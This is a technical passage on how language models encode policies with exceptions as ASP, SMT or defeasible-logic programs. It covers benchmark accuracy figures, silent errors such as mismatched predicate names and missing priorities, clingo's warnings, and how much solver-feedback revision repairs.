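| Encoding | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| file program in ASP | permitted | prohibited | no verdict | no verdict |
| SMT with implications | unknown | prohibited | unknown | unknown |
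| SMT with the equivalence and the added facts | permitted | prohibited | unknown | unknown |

But adding a new exception to the repaired version requires editing the old formula, as with the planner's constraint. Suppose `a` is open in another program and someone adds the formula `open(F) → ab(F)`. The new formula requires `a` to be abnormal, while the equivalence requires it to be normal, so no assignment satisfies both.

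Ishay and Lee measured how much this matters when models write the programs. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, they gave the same five models the same problems and had them write either ASP or SMT. In both cases the models could revise their programs after seeing the solver's output, and in neither did they get a guide to the language. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is for the same models answering directly, without a solver:

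| Task | Problems | ASP | SMT | No solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, skeptical reasoning | 200 | 92.9 | 35.8 | 59.0 |
| Defaults, credulous reasoning | 200 | 84.3 | 35.0 | 52.9 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 200 | 82.1 | 60.1 | 84.7 |
| Hardest grid puzzles | 100 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 24.2 |

With SMT, all five models scored between 32 and 38% on the default problems, close to the 33.3% that guessing would give. The SMT programs returned "unknown" for 94.5% of the skeptical problems, although that was the correct answer for only about a third of them. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got every skeptical problem right with ASP, got only 32% right with SMT. On the grid puzzles, which contain no defaults, the models did better with SMT than with ASP, which Ishay and Lee attribute to models having seen more SMT code in training. The poor results on defaults therefore can't be explained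 simply by the models being bad at writing SMT.

The third row is less clear-cut, because o4-mini reached 80% with SMT and DeepSeek V3 did better with SMT (64%) than with ASP (41.5%). When the text states which rule wins, a model can sometimes write the priority into the formulas. Ishay and Lee acknowledge that expert encodings can handle exceptions in SMT, but in their experiment these models rarely found such encodings unaided. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

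For an agent, an "unknown" works like a missing verdict: it costs permissions under deny by default and lifts prohibitions under allow by default.

### Exception chains in SMT

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, show what a deliberate encoding looks like. They describe a commercial system for deciding eligibility, and all three work for the company that sells it. It compiles a chain such as "A is required, unless B applies, unless C revokes B, unless D overrides everything" into one formula:

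```
(B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D ∨ A
```

One of their tests is an invented statute on spacecraft crews. A crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not on orbital missions (C), and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in any case (D). The first two applicants in this table come from the benchmark, and the other two are constructed:

| Applicant | B ∧ ¬C | D | A | Requirement met? |
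|---|---|---|---|---|
| aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | false | true | false | yes |
| aged 60, orbital mission, 999 hours, licence | false | false | true | yes |
| aged 60, orbital mission, 999 hours, no licence | false | false | false | no |
| aged 60, mission not recorded, 999 hours, no licence | unknown | false | false | undetermined |

This doesn't contradict Ishay and Lee's result, because the formula contains no default. Whoever writes it has already found every exception, worked out which one overrides which, and put them all in one place. The facts must also be complete, because the formal definition gives every field a value, and the spacecraft test has 11 fields. In the last row, the formula is true for a suborbital mission and false for an orbital one. The correct result there is "undetermined", which the company's test cases allow.

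A wrapper that fills in "false" for missing fields would treat the mission as suborbital and grant the exemption. The wrapper has the same effect as a closing rule, but it is in the code that prepares the facts, where a reviewer of the rules won't see it.

The formula is also either true or false once all the facts are known. For the file policy, it would be true for a and false for both b and c, so it would not distinguish a prohibition from no verdict.

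The system agreed with the expected result in all 225 test cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the expected results come from the same rules that the system runs, and no language model wrote those rules. Simpson and colleagues say they guarantee only that the solver applies a formula correctly, not that the formula matches the law. Their results on nine tasks from LegalBench, an independent legal benchmark, are better evidence. A model extracted the facts, the solver applied the rules, and 900 of 949 answers were correct. However, they had refined the instructions for three of the tasks while looking at the test cases.

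Their tests of language models that read the statute directly suggest how a formula might go wrong. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the 59-year-old with 1,000 hours in every run. The models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it applied only to people over 60. As a formula (constructed here), that reading is:

```
(B ∧ (¬C ∨ D)) ∨ A
```

The override D now sits inside the age exemption, so it can't help anyone under 60. A model that misread the statute this way while writing the rules would produce a valid formula, and the solver would reject every applicant under 60 without any sign of an error. Opus 4.6 improved from 61 to 67 correct answers out of 68 when Simpson and colleagues repeated the test in April, so this misreading may already be rarer.

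### Whether puzzle examples encourage constraints

One hypothesis is that a model writes a constraint where the text has a default because it has mostly seen ASP programs for puzzles. Like those in the previous section, these programs usually follow a pattern called generate-define-test. They generate candidate solutions, define useful terms with ordinary rules, and discard the wrong candidates with constraints. In this pattern, a sentence about what must not happen becomes a constraint.

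Published methods rely heavily on this pattern. Ishay and colleagues built it into their prompts for logic puzzles, with two worked examples per prompt, after finding that GPT-3 could not write correct programs without careful guidance. *Logic-of-Thought* (2025) also uses examples in the prompt to translate puzzles into ASP. Heyninck, van Gool and colleagues apply the pattern to timetables in *Autoformalisation Answer Set Programs for Scheduling Problems using Few-Shot Learning and Chain-of-Thought*. Their pipeline prompts separately for the facts, the choice rules, the hard constraints and the soft constraints. It has no step for defaults, and the user has to label each condition as hard or soft beforehand. This suits an exam timetable, but someone who fed the file policy into such a pipeline would have to label the hold as a hard or a soft constraint, neither of which is a default.

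Heyninck and colleagues also give an extreme example of how training data can affect a model's output. They tested a model that another team had fine-tuned on synthetic ASP rules. When asked to encode "If someone is not guilty, then they are innocent", it returned a soft constraint about assigning the colour green, which closely resembled its training data. The sentence should be encoded as an ordinary rule, perhaps with default negation. But the model was badly overfitted, and general-purpose models are unlikely to fail so crudely.

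*LLMs as ASP Programmers* provides a better test because its guide to clingo presents generate-define-test as the common structure of a program. The guide's only default is in a planning example, where a block stays where it is unless someone moves it. On skeptical default problems, the models' first attempts were correct 88.6% of the time without the guide and 80.7% with it. At first sight, this drop is what the hypothesis predicts.

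The detailed results fit this explanation less well. Almost all of the drop comes from o4-mini, which fell from 93% to 58%. The average of the other four models fell by only about one point, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.5% with the guide. The guide also lowered o4-mini's first-attempt scores on two sets of grid puzzles, from 58% to 39% and from 29% to 18%, even though programs for these puzzles need constraints. The guide seems to have hurt this model's first attempts in general. After revision, the averages on the skeptical problems were close, at 92.9% without the guide and 90.5% with it. Ishay and Lee don't analyse the cause or count how many programs used constraints in place of defaults.

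A rival explanation, unrelated to ASP, is that models misread generalisations as rules without exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 28 models on generalisations such as "birds fly", which allow exceptions. Models should treat a conclusion drawn from such a sentence as reasonable but not certain, and as certain only if the sentence begins with "all". The study found that models systematically failed to distinguish the two cases. A model that reads "temporary files may be deleted" as "all temporary files may be deleted" has dropped the exceptions before it writes any code, whatever examples its prompt contains. Results varied between models, however. On one kind of problem with contradictory information, Claude models scored above 80%, while models in the GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to 100%.

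One could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same policies with different examples in the prompt. *LOGicalThought* (2025) uses a rule language with priorities and offers a suitable contrast to the puzzle prompts. Its prompt has the model write each exception as a conflicting rule that derives the opposite conclusion, and declare that this rule overrides the general one. Such a prompt should reduce misplaced constraints if the puzzle examples cause them. If models are instead misreading the English, many of the errors should remain, though perhaps in another form. None of the studies above includes this comparison, so the hypothesis is plausible but untested.

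### When a constraint is the right choice

Some rules have no exceptions. No nurse can work two shifts at once, and a program that finds no valid timetable should report that instead of breaking the rule. Policies contain such rules too. *NOMOS* gives the example that an agent cannot modify basic-economy bookings. If the airline means this literally, a planner should include the constraint `:- modify(B), basic_economy(B).` No later rule can then create an exception.

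The wording alone doesn't show whether a rule is meant to be absolute. "The agent may not delete a file on hold" sounds as absolute as the rule about bookings, but a court order may override it. An exception may appear in another clause or document, or may not exist yet. A translator should ask the policy's owner, or at least leave room for exceptions wherever the answer is unclear.

A constraint is also the right way to tie an agent's actions to its permissions. The policy can keep its defaults as rules, and one constraint can then make the planner respect whatever they derive. Added to the file program, with a new condition in rule 2, this looks as follows:

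```
-permitted(F) :- temp(F), held(F), not ab(hold(F)).   % replaces rule 2
{delete(F)} :- temp(F).
:- delete(F), not permitted(F).
```

The planner may delete a and nothing else, because the constraint requires a derived permission and so denies by default. If the court then orders the deletion of b, two more rules are enough:

```
ab(hold(F))  :- temp(F), ordered(F).
permitted(F) :- temp(F), ordered(F).
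```

Adding the fact `ordered(b)` makes b permitted, so the planner may delete it without any change to the constraint. The planner still may not delete c or d.

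## Exceptions that never fire

A correctly worded exception never fires if the program can't derive its conditions. According to the documentation of Potassco, the collection of ASP tools that includes clingo, every atom in an answer set needs an acyclic derivation, a chain of rules that starts from facts and doesn't run in a circle. If no such chain leads to the exception's conditions, the solver gives the same verdicts as it would without the exception. This is hard to spot in a review because the rule itself may look right, and the fault often lies elsewhere, for example in the name of a fact.

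### Mismatched names

A solver treats `held` and `legal_hold` as unrelated predicates, even if a person would easily see the connection. Suppose the records contain `legal_hold(b)` instead of `held(b)` (this alteration of the file program and the others below are constructed). Rule 2 tests `held(F)`, so it no longer applies to any file, and the program stops prohibiting the deletion of b. Rule 3 still makes b abnormal, so the program gives no verdict on b, as when rule 2 is missing.

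If the records use the new name throughout, with `-legal_hold(a)` and `-legal_hold(c)` as well, rule 3 makes all four files abnormal and none has a verdict. An agent that denies by default then deletes nothing, which someone will soon notice, but an agent that allows by default deletes all four files.

Object names can also fail to match. If the records list the hold as `held(file_b)` but the file as `temp(b)`, no value of F satisfies both conditions of rule 2, and b again has no verdict.

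A mismatch in an exception's conclusion has a different effect. Suppose that rule 4 uses a longer name for the abnormality predicate:

```
abnormal(F) :- temp(F), shared(F).   % 4, with the wrong name
```

The solver derives `abnormal(c)`, but no rule uses it because rule 1 still tests `ab(F)`. As a result, c becomes permitted, just as if rule 4 were missing. An agent starts deleting c only if it denies by default, whereas with `legal_hold(b)` an agent started deleting b only if it allowed by default.

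### Names in rules that models write

The study of Australia's telecommunications code by Horner and colleagues gives direct evidence that models produce such mismatches. They had eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, translate the parts of the code on handling complaints, and compared the results with an expert encoding of 69 atoms and 52 rules. The experts consistently wrote `resolvable15Days(X)`. Most models used different names in different passages, such as `resolveIn15Days(X)`, `resolvedBy15Days(X)` and `cannotResolveIn15Days(X)`. The last name creates a further problem because it contains the negation. A reasoner doesn't process it as the opposite of the others, so it could accept both for the same complaint without finding a contradiction.

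References between clauses caused a similar failure. The code lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models wrote suitable atoms for that compliance but never used them when translating those clauses, so nothing could satisfy the conditions. Horner and colleagues call such a rule ineffective. This failure makes the program too strict because the exception grants a permission, whereas it makes the file program too lenient because the exceptions there limit one.

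An obvious explanation is that each model saw only one passage at a time and didn't know which names it had used before. Horner and colleagues therefore also gave some models all the passages in one prompt. The table counts a rule as matching if both its conditions and its conclusion have the same meaning as in an expert rule:

| Model | Passages per prompt | Atoms written | Atoms matching the experts' 69 | Rules written | Rules matching the experts' 52 |
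|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | one | 93 | 58 | 57 | 36 |
| o4-mini | one | 96 | 57 | 51 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one | 84 | 56 | 47 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | one | 77 | 56 | 47 | 32 |
| o4-mini | all | 64 | 52 | 47 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | all | 58 | 50 | 31 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | all | 64 | 54 | 36 | 29 |

All three models wrote fewer atoms when they saw the whole text, but only o4-mini got more rules right, and the other two got fewer right. Horner and colleagues observed that models often merged facts into one rule when they should have written several. Some of the extra atoms in the upper rows stand for details that the experts left out, so not all of them are duplicates.

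Other remedies did no better. Showing a model its earlier translations lowered the scores slightly. Giving it a plain list of the atoms it had already used made it reuse them more, but often in the wrong places, and Horner and colleagues dropped the idea. Having one model choose the atoms and another write the rules did worse than the best single-model setup, and most of the errors seemed to come from the choice of atoms.

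A badly chosen name has a limited effect on the study's main score. That score is based on five questions about each rule, covering its syntax, meaning, use of obligations and permissions, conditions and finally names. A rule that fails one question also fails the later ones. A passage's score is the average share of questions that its rules pass, halved if the rules leave out part of the text. Because the question about names comes last, a rule that fails only that question still gets four fifths of the full score, even if the name prevents it from ever firing. A second, stricter score counts only perfect passages. Neither score requires running the complete set of rules on a case.

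People have the same difficulty with names. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A model that translates each passage in a separate call is in much the same position as those coders before they shared terms.

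Policy-as-Logic, the IBM pipeline described earlier, uses a schema to limit the models that extract facts to a fixed vocabulary, so they can't write `legal_hold` where the program uses `held`. The schema doesn't help if the program's own rules use different names for the same predicate, as when rule 4 concludes `abnormal` and rule 1 tests `ab`.

### Negative facts that nobody states

An exception can also wait for a fact that has the right name but that nobody would think of recording. Suppose that a file on hold may not be deleted until the court releases it. These are two ways to write the prohibition:

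```
-permitted(F) :- temp(F), held(F), not released(F).   % intended
-permitted(F) :- temp(F), held(F), -released(F).      % never fires
```

The intended version keeps b prohibited until a release is on record. The version with strong negation prohibits b only if the fact `-released(b)` states that the court has not released it. Courts issue releases but don't send notices that a file is still on hold, so that fact never appears and b has no verdict. The error is again strong negation used in place of default negation, and how much harm it does depends on which facts people record.

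The prompt that Horner and colleagues gave their models contains a rule with this weakness, in an example about confidentiality. Suppliers that are not subject to Australia's Privacy Act must keep personal information about a complaint confidential, unless the telecommunications ombudsman (TIO) needs it or the consumer consents. The example translates this into three rules, where `[O]` marks an obligation and `[P]` a permission:

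```
complaintHandlingProcess(X), personalInformation(X),
-subjectPrivacyAct(X)                   => [O] -discloseInformation(X)
personalInformation(X),
requestFromTIO(X)                       => [O] discloseInformation(X)
consentDisclosurePersonalInformation(X) => [P] discloseInformation(X)
```

The duty of confidentiality applies only if the facts include a statement that the supplier is not subject to the Privacy Act. A description of a complaint might easily leave that out. The program would then derive no duty, and a system that allows disclosure by default could release the information. The condition belongs in the rule because the law does depend on the supplier's status, but someone has to make sure the facts include it.

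According to the preface to NLL2FR 2025, the workshop proceedings that include *Catch the Platypus!*, such gaps are common because laws and case descriptions are written for people, who fill in the rest from background knowledge and professional experience. *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, 2026) makes the same point about automated reasoning: case descriptions often omit facts that their writers take for granted, and the legal rules then lack a condition they need.

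They call a condition "unmentioned" if no reasonable reading of the description makes it true or false. In their example, a traffic rule covers drivers who turn left from a main road into a side road. The description is about a tractor driver who wants to turn right from a road 7.6 metres wide, and it doesn't say whether the other road is a side road. Someone would have to find that out. They distinguish this from a condition that requires a legal judgment, such as whether a road of that width is a main road.

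Fungwacharakorn and colleagues asked four models to find such gaps in six descriptions based on German traffic cases. The descriptions contained only three unmentioned conditions. GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 3.0 models found all three, and GPT-4.1 mini found two, but false alarms were common. Based on the reported scores, GPT-4.1 marked eight conditions as unmentioned, five of them wrongly, while Gemini 3.0 Flash-Lite marked only the correct three. No legal expert had checked the expected answers, so the test shows little more than that a model can sometimes notice a missing fact when asked to look for one.

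The length of a description also seems to matter. In another paper in the workshop proceedings, the same three researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite identify the legally relevant factors in cases about trade secrets and credit card applications. Short descriptions often led to errors, as did factors that depend on context. But the models had written the descriptions themselves from lists of factors, so the result doesn't show how often human authors leave facts out.

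Missing facts don't always make a program more lenient. If nobody records that b is a temporary file, for example, none of the four rules applies to b, so it gets no verdict. The risk of leniency is greatest where a permission needs few facts and its exception needs many.

### Missing and reversed priorities

In defeasible logic, an exception's conditions can all hold and it may still lose to the general rule. Simpson and colleagues identify chains of the form "A holds unless B applies, unless C overrides B" as exactly what this logic was designed for. The hold and the court-ordered deletion from the previous section form such a chain, written here with a general permission that covers every temporary file:

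```
general: temp(F)             => permitted(F)
hold:    temp(F), held(F)    => -permitted(F)
order:   temp(F), ordered(F) => permitted(F)

hold  > general
order > hold
```

The last two lines are the superiority relation. The verdicts on b depend on which priorities the translator included and in which direction:

| Priorities | b is on hold | b is on hold and the court orders its deletion |
|---|---|---|
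| `hold > general`, `order > hold` (correct) | prohibited | permitted |
| only `order > hold` | no verdict | permitted |
| only `hold > general` | prohibited | no verdict |
| none | no verdict | no verdict |
| `general > hold`, `order > hold` | permitted | permitted |
| `hold > general`, `hold > order` | prohibited | prohibited |

If a priority is missing, the conflict stays unresolved, so an agent that denies by default keeps the file. If the priority is reversed, the wrong rule takes precedence. In the fifth row, the hold never has any effect, and the agent may delete a file that a court wants preserved. The encodings in the second and fifth rows also give the right answer in the complicated case but the wrong one in the simple case, so someone who tests only the court order won't find the error.

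ASP has no separate superiority relation, so a missing priority can instead leave the program with two answer sets, as it did with the default about recent files.

Horner and colleagues left priorities out of their study because the relation seldom occurs in their dataset, and they leave it for future work. Their results therefore don't show how often a model would omit or reverse a priority. The models made other distinctions almost perfectly, labelling every atom correctly as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, but no experiment tested whether they could rank two rules.

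The confidentiality example in the prompt suggests that priorities matter even in this text. If the ombudsman requests information that a supplier must keep confidential, one rule requires disclosure and another forbids it. The example doesn't rank the two rules, so neither duty follows. If the consumer consents instead, the consent blocks the duty of confidentiality but doesn't establish a permission to disclose. A model that imitates the example will write exceptions that cancel a general rule without replacing it, even where the text calls for the exception to override the rule.

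*LOGicalThought* takes the opposite approach by having models state which rules override others. A model first selects the relevant parts of a text and builds a graph of their concepts and rules. It then uses the graph to write facts, general rules and overriding rules for ErgoAI, a reasoning engine with built-in support for exceptions. A script corrects common syntax errors, and the system discards anything that still doesn't compile.

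The last step could itself disable an exception. If the line `hold > general` above didn't compile, b would have no verdict. If the rule `hold` didn't compile either, nothing would oppose the general permission, and b would be permitted. In both cases the remaining program would compile without errors. *LOGicalThought* acknowledges that discarding parts of a program may lose important information, so the model that gives the final answer receives the graph and the whole surviving program as well as the reasoner's answers. It might detect from the graph that the program is missing an exception.

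*LOGicalThought* reports tests of the method with six models on contracts, US tax law, clinical trials and the rules of *Dungeons & Dragons*. On average, the method raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the best ordinary prompting method. For statements of the form "rule unless exception", the gain was at most 5.5 points, and accuracy on contracts fell by 0.8. Compared with step-by-step reasoning in plain language, adding only the logic program raised accuracy by 2.4 points, adding only the graph by 0.5, and adding both by 7.4. These figures measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the overrides were right. A model could reach the right answer despite a reversed override, or the wrong one despite a correct override.

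### An exception that depends on the permission it cancels

Some faulty exceptions cause an obvious failure. Suppose that an agent may publish a report unless it is under review, and that any report the agent may publish goes to review. These two constructed rules are a literal translation:

```
permitted(report) :- not review(report).
review(report)    :- permitted(report).
```

The permission triggers the review, and the review removes the permission that triggered it. To confirm that there is no answer set, one can check all four candidates against their reducts:

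| Candidate | Least model of the reduct |
|---|---|
| empty | `permitted(report)`, `review(report)` |
| `permitted(report)` | `permitted(report)`, `review(report)` |
| `review(report)` | empty |
| `permitted(report)`, `review(report)` | empty |

If a candidate lacks `review(report)`, the first rule applies and leads to `review(report)`. If it contains `review(report)`, the reduct omits the first rule, so `review(report)` cannot be derived. No candidate equals the least model of its reduct, so the solver reports that there is no answer set.

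This exception causes a problem because it fires. The exceptions in the earlier examples never fire, so the solver reports no problem. Making the review depend on something other than the permission fixes this example. With `review(report) :- draft(report).`, a draft goes to review and the agent may not publish it, but the agent may publish a report that is no longer a draft.

### Two errors together

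In the original program, file b has two safeguards, rules 2 and 3. A single error can disable one and leave the other in place.

Suppose that the records say `legal_hold(b)` and that the model has also left both negations out of rule 3, the tempting mistake described earlier:

```
ab(F) :- temp(F), held(F).   % 3, without its negations
```

Neither rule 2 nor rule 3 can now apply to b, because both wait for `held(b)`. Nothing blocks rule 1, and the program derives `permitted(b)`:

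| Version | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original program | permitted | prohibited | no verdict | no verdict |
| `legal_hold(b)` in the records | permitted | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| rule 3 tests `held(F)` | permitted | prohibited | no verdict | permitted |
| both errors | permitted | permitted | no verdict | permitted |

An agent that denies by default now deletes the one file that is certainly on hold, which neither error alone would have caused.

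Other pairs of errors give the same result. If the records contain `legal_hold(b)`, the closing rule `-held(F) :- temp(F), not held(F).` makes the program conclude that b is not on hold, so rule 3 no longer protects b. Using the wrong name and dropping `not ab(F)` from rule 1 also permits b.

Some pairs of errors are less harmful. Suppose rule 2 requires `-released(F)` and rule 3 tests `held(F)`, but the records contain the correct fact `held(b)`. Rule 2 doesn't fire, but rule 3 does, so b has no verdict. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to the danger, which depends on whether any safeguard is left for a given file.

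Repairs can mislead in a similar way. If someone sees the agent delete b and restores the negations in rule 3, the agent will leave b alone, but the prohibition will still be missing. If the owner of b later agrees to its deletion and the program has a rule that permits deletion in that case, deleting b becomes permitted without any conflict.

### What clingo reports

Clingo does give a hint about some of these errors. When an atom in a rule's body occurs in no rule head, and no fact supplies it either, clingo prints an informational message. Documentation from Potassco lists a separate code for this case, `clingo_warning_atom_undefined`. The usual causes are a misspelled predicate or a missing argument. Solving continues as normal, since the program has a well-defined meaning even if its author didn't intend it. (Potassco is still writing the guide for clingo 6, so the details may change.)

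These are the messages for the ASP programs above, with the other facts as in the original:

| Program | Changed verdict | Atom that clingo reports |
|---|---|---|
| records say `legal_hold(b)` | b: no verdict | `held(F)` |
| records say `held(file_b)` | b: no verdict | none |
| rule 4 concludes `abnormal(F)` | c: permitted | none |
| rule 2 requires `-released(F)` | b: no verdict | `-released(F)` |
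| rule 2 requires `not released(F)` (correct) | none | `released(F)` |
| records say `legal_hold(b)` and rule 3 tests `held(F)` | b and d: permitted | `held(F)` |

Clingo doesn't report `abnormal(F)` because it checks for conditions that appear in no rule's head, not for conclusions that no rule uses. It doesn't report the condition in rule 1 either, because rule 3 still has `ab(F)` as its head. If rule 3 also used the wrong name, clingo would report `ab(F)`, and both c and d would be permitted.

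The fourth and fifth rows are hard to tell apart in practice. Until a file is released, clingo prints a message for the correct rule as well as the faulty one, and the two messages differ only by a minus sign. Even the original program produces a message about `held(F)` if the records contain no file on hold. People who see such harmless messages every day are likely to stop reading them.

The message can also disappear while the error remains. Suppose the agent receives records from two offices, and one writes `held(e)` for its file while the other writes `legal_hold(b)`. The fact about e gives `held` a source, so clingo prints nothing. The program prohibits deleting e but not b, and if rule 3 has lost its negations, it permits deleting b. The check also misses reversed priorities, because every atom in an ASP program can have a source even when the program gives precedence to the wrong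 default. Clingo has no information about which default the policy's author wanted to take precedence.

Even when clingo prints a message, a wrapper that reads only the answer sets misses it, because clingo sends these messages to the standard error stream. Clingo also prints no more than 20 of them, and the option `--warn=no-atom-undefined` turns them off.

A model that does receive the message can respond to it in the wrong way. For the records with `legal_hold(b)`, one extra rule solves the problem:

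```
held(F) :- legal_hold(F).
```

The program then derives `held(b)`, and b is prohibited again. But these two rules would also make the message go away:

```
held(F)    :- on_hold(F).
on_hold(F) :- held(F).
```

Each predicate now occurs in a head, so clingo no longer prints the message that was the only sign of the error. Neither rule can ever apply, because each depends on the other's conclusion and no fact establishes either one, so file b still has no verdict.

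## How often generated programs are wrong, and what solver feedback repairs

A model can run its program, read clingo's output and revise. This removes nearly all syntax errors, but it is much less effective against errors that let the program run and give a wrong answer, including silent errors.

### The revision loop

The most detailed figures come from *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, the study by Ishay and Lee that also compared ASP with SMT. A model writes an ASP program from a problem description, and clingo runs it. The model then receives the description, its own program and clingo's output, and must either rewrite the program or accept the result. The prompt allows it to accept only when it is "absolutely sure the output is correct". The loop ends when the model accepts or after ten revisions, and no one tells the model whether its answer is right.

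Ishay and Lee ran the experiments in late 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3. The first four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The 1,000 problems were 300 puzzles, 100 planning problems, 400 problems about defaults and 200 about conflicting rules with stated priorities. On average, the models got 51.3% right when they answered directly and 54.6% right with their first program. Revising the programs raised their accuracy to 78.0%.

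One of the puzzles has six houses, each with one resident, and six occupations to assign. A model's first program contained this rule:

```
{ works_as(H,O) : house(H) } = 1 :- occupation(O).
```

The rule puts every occupation in exactly one house, but nothing stops two occupations from landing in the same house. Clingo returned an answer set in which the resident of house 1 was both a lawyer and an architect, while the residents of houses 4 and 6 had no occupation. The model rewrote the program and added the missing half:

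```
{ works_as(H,O) : occupation(O) } = 1 :- house(H).
```

Clingo then found the correct solution, and the model accepted it. The first program had run without any error message, so the loop can repair mistakes that don't produce one. It helped that the answer set put two occupations in one house, which one can see is wrong without solving the puzzle.

### What revision repairs on puzzles

Ishay and Lee classified failures only for the 300 puzzles, which contain no defaults. The counts below cover the 1,200 programs written by the four reasoning models. These models had a clingo guide of about 22,000 tokens, much longer than the compact one described earlier. The number of correct programs is derived from the other counts.

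| Outcome | First program | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 590 | 942 |
| syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |
| ran out of time | 17 | 9 |

After revision, the total number of failures dropped by more than half, but the number of wrong answer sets didn't fall, so their share of failures rose from 19% to 49%. Programs that produced an answer set were still wrong less often after revision (12%) than before (17%).

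*DSL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code in specialised languages, defines the syntax-semantic gap as the percentage of programs that pass the syntax check minus the percentage that are correct. For the puzzles, 70% of the first programs passed the syntax check and 49% were correct, a gap of 21 points. After revision, 98.5% passed and 78.5% were correct, so the gap was still 20 points.

The totals hide large differences between models:

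| Model | Syntax errors, first | Syntax errors, revised | Wrong answer sets, first | Wrong answer sets, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 1 | 39 | 18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 10 | 38 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 119 | 2 | 28 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 162 | 5 | 12 | 41 |

More than half of o4-mini's first programs didn't compile, and its number of wrong answer sets more than tripled once they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro made few syntax errors to begin with, and its number of wrong answer sets fell by half. This fits Ishay and Lee's proposed explanation that syntax errors had been hiding other flaws, which show up as wrong answers once the program compiles. However, the comparison covers only four models, and the counts don't track individual programs, so we can't tell how many of the original 117 the models fixed.

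The small rise from 117 to 127 also does not hold in general. When the models had no guide, revision reduced wrong answer sets from 127 to 97, while the number of programs with no answer set rose from 154 to 231. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for all of that increase.

### Why silent errors survive

Clingo's feedback depends on how a program fails. For a syntax error, clingo reports where the parser stopped. If the program has no answer set, clingo reports this but doesn't identify the conflicting rules. Ishay and Lee suggest adding debugging tools that do. If the program produces a wrong answer set, clingo reports success, and the model has to find the mistake by comparing the result with the description.

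Ishay and Lee regard wrong answer sets as easier to correct than missing ones, because the model has something concrete to check. That is true of the puzzle with the six houses. It is less true of a policy, as these constructed versions of the file program illustrate:

| Program | What clingo returns | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| rule 1 has an unclosed bracket | syntax error | a message with a location |
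| rule 1 has only the condition `temp(F)` | no answer set | a conflict, with no cause given |
| rule 1 lacks `not ab(F)` | an answer set that permits a, c and d | the permissions for c and d |
| the same, with only a and b in the records | the same answer set as the correct program | none |

A wrong puzzle solution usually breaks a clue, which a model can check. But `permitted(d)` is wrong only if one reads the permission as excluding files whose hold status is unknown, and a model that missed this while writing the program will probably miss it again while checking. File c is a little easier to check because the fact `shared(c)` can remind the model of the exception.

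If the records contain only a and b, even a perfect reader would find nothing wrong with the output. This is common because policies usually come without cases. In Policy-as-Logic, for example, a model writes the program before it has seen a query. If the file program has no facts, its answer set is empty whether or not rule 1 checks `ab`, so running the solver shows little more than that the program compiles.

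Another weakness is that the prompt allows the model to ignore clingo's error stream if the solution is correct. That stream carries the messages about undefined atoms, which are the only hint that a name is wrong. A model that finds the answer set plausible can therefore accept the program without investigating them.

### Wrong answers that models accept

Ishay and Lee also counted how often each model accepted a result that was in fact incorrect. These figures cover all 1,000 problems, with the compact guide:

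| Model | Accepted | Wrong among those | Share wrong | Never accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 989 | 50 | 5% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 982 | 86 | 9% | 18 |
| o4-mini | 958 | 119 | 12% | 42 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 938 | 130 | 14% | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 667 | 249 | 37% | 333 |

Stronger models accept fewer wrong answers, but they also have fewer failures and accept most of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50 wrong answers. Even if every result it never accepted was wrong, it had at most 61 failures, so it accepted at least 82% of them. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3 gives at least 43%.

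This matters if a developer lets an agent run only programs that the model has accepted. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that rule would have stopped 11 programs and let 50 wrong ones through. The rule is more useful with a weak model, which often fails to produce a program that it accepts. Ishay and Lee don't break these figures down by task, so the rate for problems about defaults could be higher or lower.

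### Revision on problems about defaults

For defaults and conflicting rules, the study reports only the percentage of correct answers. Revision helped most on conflicting rules with stated priorities, where all five models improved and the average with the compact guide rose from 57.6% to 82.4%. Because the study doesn't classify these failures, it's unclear how much of the gain came from repaired syntax.

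On skeptical questions, which ask what holds in every answer set, revision also raised the average. Credulous questions ask what holds in at least one, and there the results were mixed:

| Model | With guide, first | With guide, revised | No guide, first | No guide, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.0 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| o4-mini | 59.5 | 84.0 | 89.5 | 82.0 |
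| DeepSeek R1 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.0 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | 80.3 | 81.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |

Three of the five models did worse after revising with the guide, and the average score fell by three points when the models revised without it. Changes of a few points may be due to chance, since each score is based on 200 problems and the first-attempt scores appear to come from a single run. DeepSeek V3's drop of almost 16 points is harder to attribute to chance. The model must have broken some programs that gave the right answer at first.

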